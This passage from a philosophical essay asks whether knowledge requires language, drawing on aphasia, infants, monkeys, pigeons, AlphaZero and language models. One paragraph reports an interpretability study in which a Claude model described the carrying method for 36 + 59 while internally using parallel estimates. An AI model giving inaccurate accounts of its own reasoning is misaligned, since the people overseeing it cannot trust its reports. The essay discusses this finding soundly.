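Other studies link impaired language to poorer reasoning and numeracy. *Is There a Causal Link* reviews studies by Juliana Baldo and her colleagues, which found that stroke patients with worse language also did worse at sorting cards by changing rules and at completing visual patterns. Aphasic patients had particular trouble with patterns that required reasoning about relations. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* notes that in earlier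 groups of patients, those with global aphasia, the most severe kind, had the worst problems with numbers. These correlations don't show that reasoning depends on language, because a stroke often damages neighbouring areas with different functions. One patient who reasons well without language would be enough to show that reasoning doesn't require it.

But it is not clear that anyone has found such a patient. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* objects that the patients in the famous cases lost grammar but kept many words, so they may still have had some inner speech. Its own patients, who could not match simple words to pictures, reasoned poorly. The objection is fair, because S.A., S.O. and P.R. matched over 90% of spoken words to the right pictures. It is less convincing for arithmetic, because S.A. and S.O. calculated well despite handling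 number words poorly. However, they used written numerals, which are symbols they had been taught, and by writing down an answer they were also reporting it. The three men show that a person can know the answer to a sum without being able to form a sentence, which refutes only the verbal accounts that require sentences.

All these patients had spoken normally for decades before their illness. Varley and colleagues allow that grammar may help children to learn mathematics, even if adults can manage without it. They also mention people who are good at mathematics although their language never developed normally, which suggests that mathematics and language may be separate from the start. A follower of Sellars could still say that the men became knowers by learning to give reasons and kept that status when they lost the words.

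Others reject the idea that these patients lost language. Adams argues that the patients support Jerry Fodor's theory that people think in an unspoken inner code structured like a language. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, answers Fedorenko and colleagues by claiming that language creates thoughts and that we use it mainly to communicate with ourselves. If "language" means an inner system of this kind, a patient's failure to understand sentences does not show that she has lost it. But then her silence, like a pigeon's, would be no evidence of whether she has it, and even if knowledge depends on language, someone who cannot talk could still have knowledge.

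### Following instructions without moving

Some people with severe brain injuries are awake but don't visibly follow commands. Researchers can ask such a patient to imagine playing tennis and then visiting her home while a scanner records changes in her brain activity. If the changes resemble those in healthy volunteers who follow the same instructions, she is probably following them too. A patient who follows commands in ways that only brain recordings can detect has cognitive motor dissociation. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes these patients from others whose brains respond to speech but show no sign of conscious processing.

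*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results for 353 adults from six centres. Examiners tested each patient at the bedside. Within a week of that examination, researchers gave the patient commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" and looked for a response using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in the brain, electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, or both.

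Of the 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25%) responded in at least one test. These included 32 of the 101 patients who showed some signs of consciousness, such as following an object with their eyes, and 28 (20%) of the 140 whom the bedside examination had classed as unconscious. A 2026 article, *Can she hear me?*, gives a figure of up to one in four for patients classed as unconscious, a little higher than these results support.

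Chance is unlikely to explain so many responses. If each method gave a false positive for one patient in twenty, we would expect about 16 among the 241, not 60. But the proportion is uncertain. It ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different tasks and recruited different kinds of patients. The fMRI and EEG results also hardly agreed. A negative result means little, because only 43 of the 112 patients who did visibly follow commands responded in the tests. Bodien and colleagues suggest that imagining something for minutes at a time may take more memory and concentration than squeezing a hand once.

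A patient could hardly keep imagining tennis on request without understanding the request, yet she would look the same to people at her bedside if she did not understand it. Her case is therefore evidence against equating understanding with outward behaviour. A behaviourist might say that she is still disposed to move when asked and that her injury prevents it. But we expect that she would squeeze a hand if she recovered the use of her own because she already understands the words. Skinner can explain her case more easily because he counted imagining as private behaviour, so on his view she is behaving appropriately in a way that only a scanner can detect.

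The scans give the same sort of reason to think she has experiences as a spoken answer would, but they do not prove it, since one can conceive of a zombie that followed the same instructions. Some patients can also use scans to answer questions. In 2010 Martin Monti and his colleagues reported that a man who had seemed to be in a vegetative state had correctly answered yes-or-no questions about his life by imagining tennis for one answer and his home for the other. His doctors could not establish any communication with him at the bedside.

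## What young children and animals know without saying it

Infants and animals have never had language, so their abilities are a better test of whether knowledge needs it than those of patients with aphasia, who may owe what they know to the language they once had. But infants and animals cannot tell us what they know, so experimenters have to infer it from where they look or what they choose. Children who can already talk make a useful comparison, because we can check such inferences against what the children say.

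### Children whose words lag behind

Anyone who sees that adding a number and then subtracting it changes nothing can use this as a shortcut to solve 18 + 24 − 24 at once. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, gave German second graders such problems to find out whether children use the shortcut before they can report it. According to Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, eight of the 39 children already used the shortcut in the first session, so the researchers followed the other 31 through seven more weekly sessions. They filmed and timed each child and asked after every problem how the child had solved it.

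The researchers recorded a shortcut if a child answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating and said that she had not calculated. They recorded an "unconscious shortcut" if she met the first two conditions but said that she had added and subtracted the numbers. Almost 90% of the children used the unconscious shortcut before they first reported the conscious one. Their average time fell from 12 seconds on the three sums before they first used the unconscious shortcut to under 3 seconds when they first used it. One group had four sessions of only sums that the shortcut solves. On the three sums before these children first reported the shortcut, they used it without reporting it 80% of the time, compared with 9% over the whole experiment.

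Most of the children described the shortcut correctly a few sums later, so they had the words for it. But a child who has explained for weeks that she added and then subtracted may go on saying so out of habit. Siegler explains the delay with a computer model in which a child can describe a method once the total time she has spent using it exceeds a threshold. If the threshold were 10 seconds, she could describe a 12-second calculation after doing it once, but would have to use a 2.5-second shortcut five times before she could describe it. The model reproduces the delay, but its designers included the threshold for that purpose, so the model is not independent evidence that the children were unaware of what they were doing.

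The children also probably did not know the principle behind the shortcut. Some of them later used it on sums such as 18 + 24 + 24, where it gives the wrong answer, and those who had practised only on suitable sums made this mistake more often. *How we use what we learn in Math* suggests that younger children know that the shortcut works for a certain class of sums without deliberately checking whether the principle applies. Like the people who learnt Jurchiș's artificial grammars, these children could give the answer but not say how they had reached it. Their grasp of the shortcut before they could report it looks more like know-how than knowledge of a truth about arithmetic.

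Three-year-olds sometimes say the opposite of what their behaviour suggests. In a standard test of false belief, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a drawer and goes out, and someone moves it to a cupboard. Children under four usually say that Maxi will look for it in the cupboard. In 1994 Wendy Clements and Josef Perner told children a similar story and watched their eyes while the children waited for the character to reappear. He could come out in either of two places, depending on where he thought the object was. Children younger than 2 years 11 months did not look to the place that matched his belief. Most three-year-olds did, but many of them said that he would go to where the object really was.

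Misunderstanding the question does not seem to explain the gap between where children look and what they answer. Researchers found the same gap in 192 three- and four-year-olds in China, even when the question used a Mandarin verb for thinking something falsely, which should have made it clearer. The children also did not seem to be blurting out the real location because they could not help it. Changing how hard it was to resist naming that location affected their answers no more than it affected where they looked.

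Ted Ruffman and his colleagues then let children bet counters on where the character would appear. Betting takes no words, but children who had looked to the right place still bet confidently on the wrong one, so the gap is not simply between what they know and what they can say. They use information to direct their gaze that they don't use in deliberate choices, much as G.Y. could say which way an arrow pointed but could not give the opposite direction. A functionalist has little reason to say these children know where the character will go, especially as they sincerely say he will go somewhere else.

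### Looking and reaching in infants

Infants cannot answer questions, so researchers often measure how long they look at something. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle until they lost interest. The researchers then put a box behind the screen. In one event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped where the box would block it. In the other, it swung all the way over, as though the box had gone. The infants looked longer at the second event, even though they had already tired of that movement. The researchers concluded that infants know that a hidden box still exists and that a screen cannot pass through it. Critics replied that infants may prefer to watch the longer movement.

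Infants of this age do not usually search for a toy after someone has covered it with a cloth, even if they can grasp it. Two-year-olds have similar trouble finding a ball that has rolled behind a screen with doors in it. They often open the wrong door, although they can see the top of the wall that must have stopped the ball.

There are several possible reasons why looking and reaching tests give different results. Reaching for a hidden toy takes planning, and an infant may know where it is without being able to work out how to get it. Her memory of the toy may also be strong enough to make her look longer but too weak to guide her reach. Or she may have had no expectation until the screen moved. She can look longer just because she notices afterwards that something is odd, but to search she has to work out where the toy is before she sees it.

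If planning is the problem, the infant is a little like a patient who understands a command but cannot move; if the information is too weak or isolated to guide anything but her gaze, she is more like a patient with blindsight. We can't tell from looking times alone which comparison is right. An easier search could help us find out, for example one where the toy is hidden by darkness instead of a cloth, so that she only has to reach straight for it. Infants reach for objects in the dark at a younger age than they search under cloths, which suggests that planning is at least part of the problem.

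Looking times are better evidence against Skinner's claim that we learn to tell things apart only through reinforcement. Four-month-olds who have grown tired of one colour look longer at a different one, though nobody has rewarded them for noticing the difference. This shows that they can distinguish some colours without being taught, but not that they know anything about colours.

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Baillargeon published a more ambitious experiment, which tested whether infants understand beliefs. They found that 15-month-olds looked longer when a woman searched for a toy somewhere other than where she falsely believed it was. If infants can grasp that someone's belief is false, Davidson was wrong to think that only a creature with a language has the concept of belief. But the infants could have formed the right expectation from a simpler rule about what people see and do, that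 they look for things where they last saw them, without any understanding of belief.

Other researchers have struggled to reproduce some of the early results on belief. ManyBabies, a collaboration of infant laboratories in many countries, therefore planned a large test that begins with a simpler contrast. Toddlers aged 18 to 27 months watch one character chase another, which hides. The quarry then moves to a new hiding place, and the chaser either sees this or does not. The researchers want to know whether toddlers look ahead differently when the chaser knows where the quarry is than when it does not. A toddler could succeed without any idea of a false belief, so success would not refute Davidson.

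### Monkeys that decline a test

A person can often tell whether she has remembered a telephone number correctly without dialling it, as Times Higher Education noted in its report on an experiment with monkeys. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, gave two monkeys a way to show that they could do something similar. He showed a monkey a picture and, after a delay, let it choose whether to take a test in which it had to pick out that picture from several others. If it took the test and was right, it got a favourite food. If it declined, it got a food it liked less. On some trials it had to take the test.

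The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* adds that after longer delays they remembered less and declined more tests. In later experiments, monkeys also declined more often if nobody had shown them a picture to remember. Griffin, in *Animals know more than we used to think*, welcomed Hampton's result as a contribution to the study of animal awareness, though he noted that even some scientists who study animal cognition strongly object to considering the subject at all.

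Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, review simpler explanations for why monkeys decline some memory tests. A monkey might learn that tests after a long delay usually go badly, and decline them without consulting its memory. If so, it should no longer decline appropriately when the conditions change. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, found that monkeys went on declining appropriately in several new conditions. In another experiment, researchers disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic brain stimulation. The monkey still declined at the right times, although nothing on the screen could have indicated that its memory was worse.

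Monkeys can judge their memory for the order of pictures as well as for single pictures. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, they saw a list of pictures and were tested on which of two had come first. They found this hardest when few other pictures had come between the two, and they were most likely to decline those tests.

When the test and the option to decline appear together, a monkey may decline without judging its own memory. If it remembers nothing, it may feel no pull towards any of the pictures and press the other button by default. Hampton avoided this problem by offering the choice before the test appeared. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025) compared the two arrangements in six monkeys. They judged their memory accurately both before they saw the test and during it, but were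 most accurate when they could see the test and it depended on whether a picture looked familiar.

Peter Carruthers has defended an explanation that is harder to rule out. He suggests that a monkey with a poor memory of the picture feels anxious and declines the test to escape the feeling, without representing its own ignorance. The psychologist Josef Perner makes a related point, that being uncertain is different from knowing that one is uncertain. In reply, Subias and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex. The monkeys became worse at judging whether they were right but did as well as before on the task itself, so the judgement depends on something besides the memory. But that something could be a feeling of unease that a weak memory normally causes, which would not require the monkey to represent its own ignorance.

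People may judge their own memory in much the same way as monkeys do. They often rely on indirect signs, such as how easily an answer comes to mind, and these signs can mislead them. Monkeys make similar mistakes. In one experiment they were more confident about high-contrast pictures than about low-contrast ones, although they remembered both equally well. If a person can know that she has forgotten a number because she feels that it won't come, then a monkey that relies on a feeling may also know something about its memory. To credit only the person with knowledge, we would have to add that she understands what the feeling means, and it is hard to say what a monkey would have to do to show that it understood this too.

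Radford's Albert, who thought he was guessing when he knew the date, was worse at judging his own memory than these monkeys were. On Sosa's scheme, Albert has animal knowledge without reflective knowledge, and the monkeys may have some of both. The monkeys have no words, and declining is at most a very limited kind of report. So if their choices express a belief about their memory, reflective knowledge does not require language.

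### Pigeons that ask and answer

Pigeons have not reliably passed tests like Hampton's, but they can learn to signal what they see. Epstein, Lanza and Skinner (1980), in *Symbolic Communication Between Two Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)*, put two birds, Jack and Jill, on either side of a clear partition, each with its own keys. The exchange went as follows:

1. Jack pecked a key marked WHAT COLOR?, which lit up.
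2. Jill put her head through a curtain to look at a light that Jack could not see. It was red, green or yellow.
3. She pecked a key marked R, G or Y, which also lit up.
4. Jack pecked a key marked THANK YOU, which gave Jill some grain.
5. He then pecked one of three coloured keys. If it matched the hidden light, he got some grain too.

Each bird had spent five weeks learning its part alone. If both had pecked at random, they would have completed the exchange correctly about 11% of the time. They did so more than half the time in their first session together, and more than 90% of the time after five days of living together in the chamber. When the experimenters covered Jill's letter keys, Jack chose the right colour on only 30% of 135 trials, about what he would have scored by guessing. So he had been relying on the letters, not on Jill's movements or sounds.

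Jill seems to be what Craig called an informant. She can see something that Jack cannot, she is nearly always right, and he uses her answer to get what he wants. But the experimenters explained the birds' behavior by past rewards. Jack pecked WHAT COLOR? because doing so had reliably led to a lit letter, and then to grain. Jill looked behind the curtain and pecked a letter because doing this when that key was lit had brought her grain. They added that the same kind of account could explain comparable human language.

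An answer can express knowledge even if training explains it. A boy who learns his tables by repetition and reward may still know that seven eights are fifty-six. He knows it, rather than merely reciting it, if he can use it in other ways, such as working out the price of seven tickets at eight pounds each. So even if training completely explains Jill's signal, she may still know that the light is red, and a person's report may still prove more than hers. Nobody tested whether Jill could use what she saw behind the curtain for anything except pecking a letter.

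A later experiment makes her signals look even less like testimony. In *"Lying" in the pigeon*, Lanza, Starr and Skinner (1982) rewarded reports of red more generously than reports of yellow or green, and both birds for a time reported another colour as red. They may simply have pecked more at the key that was rewarded more, whereas we would say that a person who did this for money knew the true colour and was lying. One could test this by letting a bird that had just reported yellow as red choose a coloured key, with grain for matching the hidden light. If it chose yellow, it would have kept the information about the true colour despite misreporting it.

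Pigeons can also learn to signal what is happening inside them. Skinner thought that people describe their feelings badly because those who teach them the words cannot see what they feel. Lubinski and Thompson (1987), in *An Animal Model of the Interpersonal Communication of Interoceptive (Private) States*, avoided this problem by using drugs to produce the inner states themselves. They injected three pigeons with cocaine (a stimulant), pentobarbital (a depressant) or salt water. Each bird learnt to report its injection by pecking one of three lettered keys, which stood for "stimulant", "depressant" and "no drug". A correct peck set off a flashing blue light, during which the bird could get food or water. The birds took about seven months to become reliable.

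A second pigeon then pecked a key that the researchers called "How do you feel?" and used the first pigeon's answer to choose among keys standing for the three injections. Lubinski and Thompson counted only the first exchange of each day, because once a bird had received food it could repeat whatever it had just done. Over 40 days, all three birds identified each injection correctly at least 90% of the time. The birds then received two new drugs, amphetamine and chlordiazepoxide (Librium), and reported the first as a stimulant and the second as a depressant on 23 of 24 occasions.

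The birds also kept answering when they were neither hungry nor thirsty and got only the flashing light for it. They were right on the first exchange in 17 of 18 such sessions. This makes it less likely that the letters were merely a way of asking for food. The birds also did not seem to be going by how fast they were pecking, since they took about 380 to 430 seconds to earn 40 rewards whichever injection they had received.

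The birds clearly had information about their own bodies, but it is less clear that they knew how they felt. A pigeon could, for example, classify amphetamine with cocaine because both make its heart race, whether or not it consciously feels anything. The primatologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh, who had taught chimpanzees to exchange symbols, had already objected that Jack and Jill did not really communicate, because electrical circuits imposed the consequences and neither bird had grown up among speakers. Lubinski and Thompson pointed out in reply that people also communicate through machines. But they did not think the birds' exchanges were language in the usual sense, and saw no reason to credit the birds with grammar or complex intentions.

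The pigeon that pecks a red key for grain cannot say anything about it. Jill, another pigeon, can say "red", at least in the sense of passing the information on, but this hardly makes it more certain that she knows anything. We would want to know whether either bird can combine the information with other things it has learnt. A monkey that declines a memory test has no symbol for the picture it has forgotten, but its behaviour is still better evidence of knowledge about itself than anything the pigeons signalled.

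### What remains of the language requirement

Davidson's argument depended on the idea that a believer must be able to discover its own mistakes. Subias and colleagues describe an experiment that comes close to testing this. Chimpanzees and children looked through windows into two boxes holding rewards of different sizes and chose one. The experimenters then turned the boxes to show another side, where lenses could make the smaller reward look larger. When the second view conflicted with the first, the chimpanzees and the five-year-olds tended to look in from the top before making their final choice, but the three-year-olds did not.

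The chimpanzees treated their first impression as something that might be mistaken, which roughly meets the modest version of Davidson's requirement. The three-year-olds could talk but did not do this, so the ability to speak is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A simpler explanation is that two conflicting views leave a chimpanzee undecided between the boxes, so it looks around until something settles the matter. But Davidson's man with the missing coin might behave in much the same way. If a creature without language can notice a conflict and check the facts, it is hard to see what more it needs in order to have beliefs.

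In a second experiment with the boxes, a partner saw what was inside and pointed to the box that the chimpanzee or child had not chosen. Children of both ages tended to check again, but the chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. This gives the other side some support, because the chimpanzees responded to conflicting evidence but not to a challenge, and Sellars thinks the ability to answer challenges is what matters.

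Sellars's followers can also say that experiments of this kind were never relevant. O'Shea quotes Rorty's remark that Sellars offered no theory of "how knowledge is born in the infant breast". Rorty reads Sellars as distinguishing facts from rules. On this reading, coming under the rules is a matter of social standing, like having the right to vote, so measuring how long infants look at something could not refute the claim.

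The reply is consistent, but it is less attractive if nothing an animal did could count. Nelson argues that it would then make sense to imagine "normative zombies", people who behave exactly as we do but never follow or break a rule. We could not tell whether our neighbours were like this. He thinks Brandom avoids this problem by holding that rules emerge from what people do. On a view like Brandom's, an animal could join the practice by behaving in the right ways, for instance by checking its answer when another animal disagreed and getting others to check theirs. Jack's keys let him ask Jill what colour the light was and thank her, but he had no key for asking how she knew.

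Defenders of the language requirement can reserve the word "knowledge" for those who can answer such questions. They then have to accept that infants, monkeys and chimpanzees may lack knowledge in this sense and still have much of what people usually mean by the word. A chimpanzee that has seen where the food went takes it from the right tube, while one that has not seen tends to look inside the tubes first. When looking takes more effort, apes skip more of the unnecessary looks but keep most of the necessary ones. Anyone who denies that the chimpanzee that saw the food *knows* where it is will need another word for how it differs from the one that did not.

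## Knowledge in artificial systems

Neither a chess engine nor a chimpanzee can describe its internal states in words. Researchers infer a chimpanzee's states from behaviour, such as where it looks or what it reaches for, but they can read every number inside a chess engine. The numbers are unlabelled, so researchers still have to work out which of them, if any, are about bishops or kings.

### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

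AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learnt chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. It uses a neural network, a large set of simple connected units arranged in layers. Given a position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the game's result, and a search procedure uses these to look ahead.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked whether AlphaZero's network had arrived at ideas that human players use. They fed it positions from human games and recorded how active its units were. For each human concept, such as being in check or having both bishops, they looked for a weighted sum of these activities, called a linear probe, that would show whether the concept applied. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions, tested it on 30,000 others, and found that they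 could recover many human concepts at least in part.

The probes generally did badly when given only the raw description of the board, or the network's state before any training, which suggests that their later success depended on what the network had learned and not on the concepts being easy to read off the board. For many concepts, they began to do well only after about 32,000 of the million training steps. One probe was trained to predict the score that Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, would give a position. In 12 of its worst errors, it rated the position better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The network had apparently already accounted for the capture.

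McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind show correlation, not causation. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the hand does not use this information. Likewise, the network might carry the information that a king is in check without using it to choose a move.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players do *not* have. They started from AlphaZero's own choices. When it searches, it prefers one line of play and rejects others, so they compared the network's activity along a preferred line (z⁺) with its activity along a rejected one (z⁻). They then looked for a set of weights v that solved this problem:

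Minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t.

Under this condition, the concept must be at least as present along the line AlphaZero chose as along the one it rejected. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the total size of the weights, favours concepts that involve few units.

Many sets of weights found this way might mean nothing, so the researchers kept only concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if examples of it helped another network improve at similar positions, and new if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. In one example, most players would attack Black's exposed king with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep White's advantage.

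The last step was to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often afterwards. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports gains of 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points, with 36 to 48 puzzles for each player. If the puzzles were divided evenly among the three stages, each stage had only 12 to 16, and a gain of 6 points could be a single puzzle. Because all four players received the teaching, the study can't show how much they would have improved through practice alone. Schut and colleagues rightly call the human part of the study preliminary.

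Still, if the grandmasters did learn something, they learnt it without anyone putting it into words. The researchers found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, so they taught by example, as a master teaches an apprentice. In Craig's terms, AlphaZero was a source of information rather than an informant, since people had to extract what it had learnt. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, argue that the strongest systems of this family search using valuations that no one can state, and connect this with Polanyi's tacit knowledge. The remedy they recommend is a kind of computer memory, and it deserves some caution because two of the four work for the firm that sells it. But their observation seems correct, and the grandmasters' progress suggests that people can sometimes learn what they cannot state.

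### Machines with expectations and needs

Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos*, tested a model that had been trained on videos of ordinary scenes to predict parts hidden from it. Using a method from infant psychology, they showed the model pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible. In one kind of impossible clip, an object goes behind a screen and is gone when the screen moves away. The researchers measured how far each clip departed from the model's predictions. The impossible clips departed further, which suggests that the model expected hidden objects to persist. Models that predicted individual pixels did little better than chance, as did the language models of the time that could process video.

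The model makes its prediction before the event, and its surprise is measured by the size of the prediction error. The result therefore cannot come merely from noticing afterwards that something was odd, as an infant's longer looking might. But infants who look longer often fail to search for the object, and this model did not have to find anything. A functionalist would want to see the same prediction guide a robot's arm before saying that the model knows where the object is.

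*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does act on its predictions. The agent moves about a simple virtual world and must keep three needs within certain limits to "survive". It has no direct access to its simulated body, so it infers from limited signals which need is most pressing and what would satisfy it. It changes its plans as its confidence rises or falls. Solms and his colleagues suggest that these changes in confidence are the physical basis of feeling.

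The agent cannot report anything, so Solms and colleagues have to infer its states. They consider a test from animal research. Zebrafish return to a place where they have received cocaine, which meets no bodily need, and many scientists conclude that the fish like how it feels. In an informal vote at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, experts chose this as the most convincing test of consciousness in a non-human. The equivalent for the agent would be a place with signals that used to mean a need was about to be met but no longer do. Solms and colleagues predict that the agent would keep returning there, but they have not reported running the test.

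They also admit that success would prove little, since an agent with a faulty sensor and no experience could pass. They base their case on the mechanism instead, and think the agent has its own point of view because it works from a model of its body that can be wrong. But a ship's navigation system also keeps an estimate of the ship's position, which can be wrong, and adjusts its confidence in that estimate as signals arrive. Few people would conclude from this that the system has experiences. The agent also has needs and must choose between them, but it is not obvious why that would turn an estimate into an experience.

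The mechanism is more promising for the question of knowledge. Dretske held that it must be possible for a belief to be false, and the agent's estimate that it is about to meet a need can be wrong. The agent also combines its estimates to decide what to do. So it may have something like beliefs about its own condition, whether or not it feels anything.

### What language models hold and what they say

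A language model learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of human writing, and a chatbot is a service built around one. These systems produce plenty of speech, but it is difficult to tell what that speech is evidence of.

A model may fail to output something it has stored. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with facts. For each question, they paired each right answer in a set with each wrong one, and defined the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. With two right answers and three wrong ones there are six pairs, so a model that ranked five correctly would score 5/6.

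"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" compared an external score, based on how likely a model was to produce each answer, with an internal score from a probe that read the model's internal activity. Across the three models tested, knowledge measured by the internal score exceeded knowledge measured by the external score by an average of 40%. In some cases the probe ranked every right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced a right answer once in 1,000 attempts.

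This looks like the reverse of Radford's example, in which Albert gave the right date but did not think he knew it. A closer comparison may be someone who cannot recall an actor's name but picks it out at once from a list. We usually say that she knew the name. But she recognises it herself, whereas here the researchers identified the right answer using a probe they had trained on answers marked right or wrong. If nothing in the model ever uses the information, the model has it only in the sense that a child's hand has information about the child's age. Showing that the model knows the answer would require showing that the information affects something the model does, such as whether it accepts the answer when someone else suggests it.

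A model may also say something untrue about itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. Two processes ran side by side. One estimated the rough total, and the other worked out that the last digit must be 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

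The German schoolchildren who misreported their shortcut made a similar mistake, but they had earlier used the method they described. The model presumably learnt its explanation from people's accounts of how they do sums, and it learnt separately how to do sums itself. Both this study and the one on hidden facts used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so their results may not hold for current models. The studies do show that a system's skill and its description of that skill can have quite different origins.

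The same problem is harder when a system talks about experience, because nobody can check the description against the process. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, distinguishes between experience, the report of it, and what the listener contributes. If a chatbot writes that the thought of deletion makes it uneasy, a reader understands the sentence by drawing on her own unease. The chatbot was trained on many sentences that people wrote because they were uneasy, so it could produce this one whether or not it felt anything. This is a good reason to give such sentences little weight, but it is not evidence that the chatbot has no experience.

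Examining a system's internal workings does not fully settle whether it has experience. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues described internal representations that a language model can put into words. If the model can also use them in reasoning and action, they resemble Block's access-conscious states. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, think that some programs built around language models may already share information in the way required by global workspace theory, the account of consciousness Berger discussed. But matching the theory shows that a machine has experience only if the theory is true of machines, and the evidence for it comes mostly from people, who were already assumed to be capable of experience.

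### An engine and a chatbot compared

The four accounts of knowledge lead to different conclusions about these systems. Two examples are AlphaZero in the position where retreating the queen keeps White's advantage, and a chatbot built on the model that adds 36 and 59.

| Account | AlphaZero: the queen's retreat keeps the advantage | The chatbot: 36 + 59 is 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness-based | Does not know, unless it has experience | Does not know, unless it has experience |
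| Language-based | Does not know; it can neither state this nor give a reason | Knows, if it can really give reasons |
| Behaviourist | Knows, if it finds such moves reliably | Knows, if it adds reliably |
| Functionalist | Knows, if the state behind the move also guides its other play | Knows the sum, but not how it reached it |

On the consciousness-based account, the chatbot's fluency gives it no advantage over the engine. Smithies would say that if neither has experience, neither has any justification for its answer. He would have to say this even if both were always right, and even if the grandmasters, who do have experience, gained knowledge by studying the engine's moves.

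The language-based account separates the two systems most sharply, and it is more favourable to the chatbot than one might expect. The chatbot's explanation that it carried the 1 misdescribes what happened inside it, but is still a good reason to believe that the answer is 95. Sellars distinguished justifying a claim from describing the process behind it, so the false description counts against the chatbot's knowledge of itself but need not count against its knowledge of the sum. Unlike Brandom's parrot, the chatbot can also draw conclusions from its answer, for example that a £36 coat and a £59 coat together cost less than £100.

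A follower of Brandom could still object that a speaker must be committed to what she says and open to correction. Chuma and colleagues compare language models to sophists, who give persuasive reasons without caring whether those reasons are good. The test would be whether the chatbot keeps its answer of 95 when challenged without good grounds, gives it up when someone finds a real mistake, and then also gives up whatever it had inferred from that answer. A system could pass this test in arithmetic but fail it in history.

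It is also unclear who or what would be committed. Khadangi points out that a single "I" on the screen may refer to a trained model, a stored conversation, a database and a search tool together. If the service looks up the capital of Austria and reports it correctly, the model itself may still have had no information about Austria. Another copy of the model may say something different in another conversation. The question comes up less often with AlphaZero, though even there the move that the network alone ranks highest might not be the one selected when the network is combined with search.

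Behaviourists can treat the engine and the chatbot alike, because playing a move and writing a number are both responses. Ryle's stricter standard depends on how each copes with something new, which AlphaZero does well within chess. The hidden facts are harder for behaviourists to account for, because a model that never produces an answer in 1,000 attempts seems to have no disposition to give it. They could say that the model does not know the answer, or look for another response that shows it does, such as a choice from a list.

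Functionalists need to know more about a system's internal workings than a successful probe shows before they decide whether it knows something. For AlphaZero, they would want evidence that changing the state the probe detects changes its choice of move. Even then, its knowledge would be narrow, because the state that makes it retreat the queen has no connection with anything outside chess, and the engine could not use it to tell a beginner what went wrong.

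Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the case for belief is clearest in what they call language agents, which combine a language model with a written record of observations, goals and plans. In one simulated town, an agent with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party invited every resident and used their suggestions to plan it. The sentences in an agent's record combine to affect what it does next, much as beliefs do. Most theories of belief would count such an agent as a believer, though a theory that requires believers to be disposed to have certain experiences might call it a borderline case. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are less sure about language models on their own, which may not have stable enough desires to count as agents.

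### Measuring awareness separately

A designer who has to decide whether a robot can work safely beside people cannot wait for philosophers to agree on these verdicts. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, January 2026) proposes assessing the awareness of machines without asking whether they are conscious. It defines awareness as a system's ability to process, store, retrieve and use information in pursuit of a goal. This definition is close to how Chalmers used the word in 1995 and quite unlike Silva's factual awareness. Unlike Block's access consciousness, it does not require the information to be available to a single subject. A swarm of drones could be aware in this sense even if no single drone had all the information.

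Their method is to measure abilities and not single performances. A robot that crosses a room once may have been lucky, so a test should vary the lighting, the obstacles and the task. The results would go into a profile with five provisional dimensions:

- spatial awareness, such as finding a route;
- temporal awareness, such as anticipating what comes next;
- self-awareness, which here means only monitoring one's own physical state;
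- metacognitive awareness, such as judging one's confidence and opting out;
- agentive awareness, such as recognising which actions are possible.

A chatbot that declined to answer when it was likely to be wrong would do well on the fourth dimension, as Hampton's monkeys would, but might lack the third entirely. The proposal allows for other dimensions, such as social ones, that matter more for chatbots than for robots.

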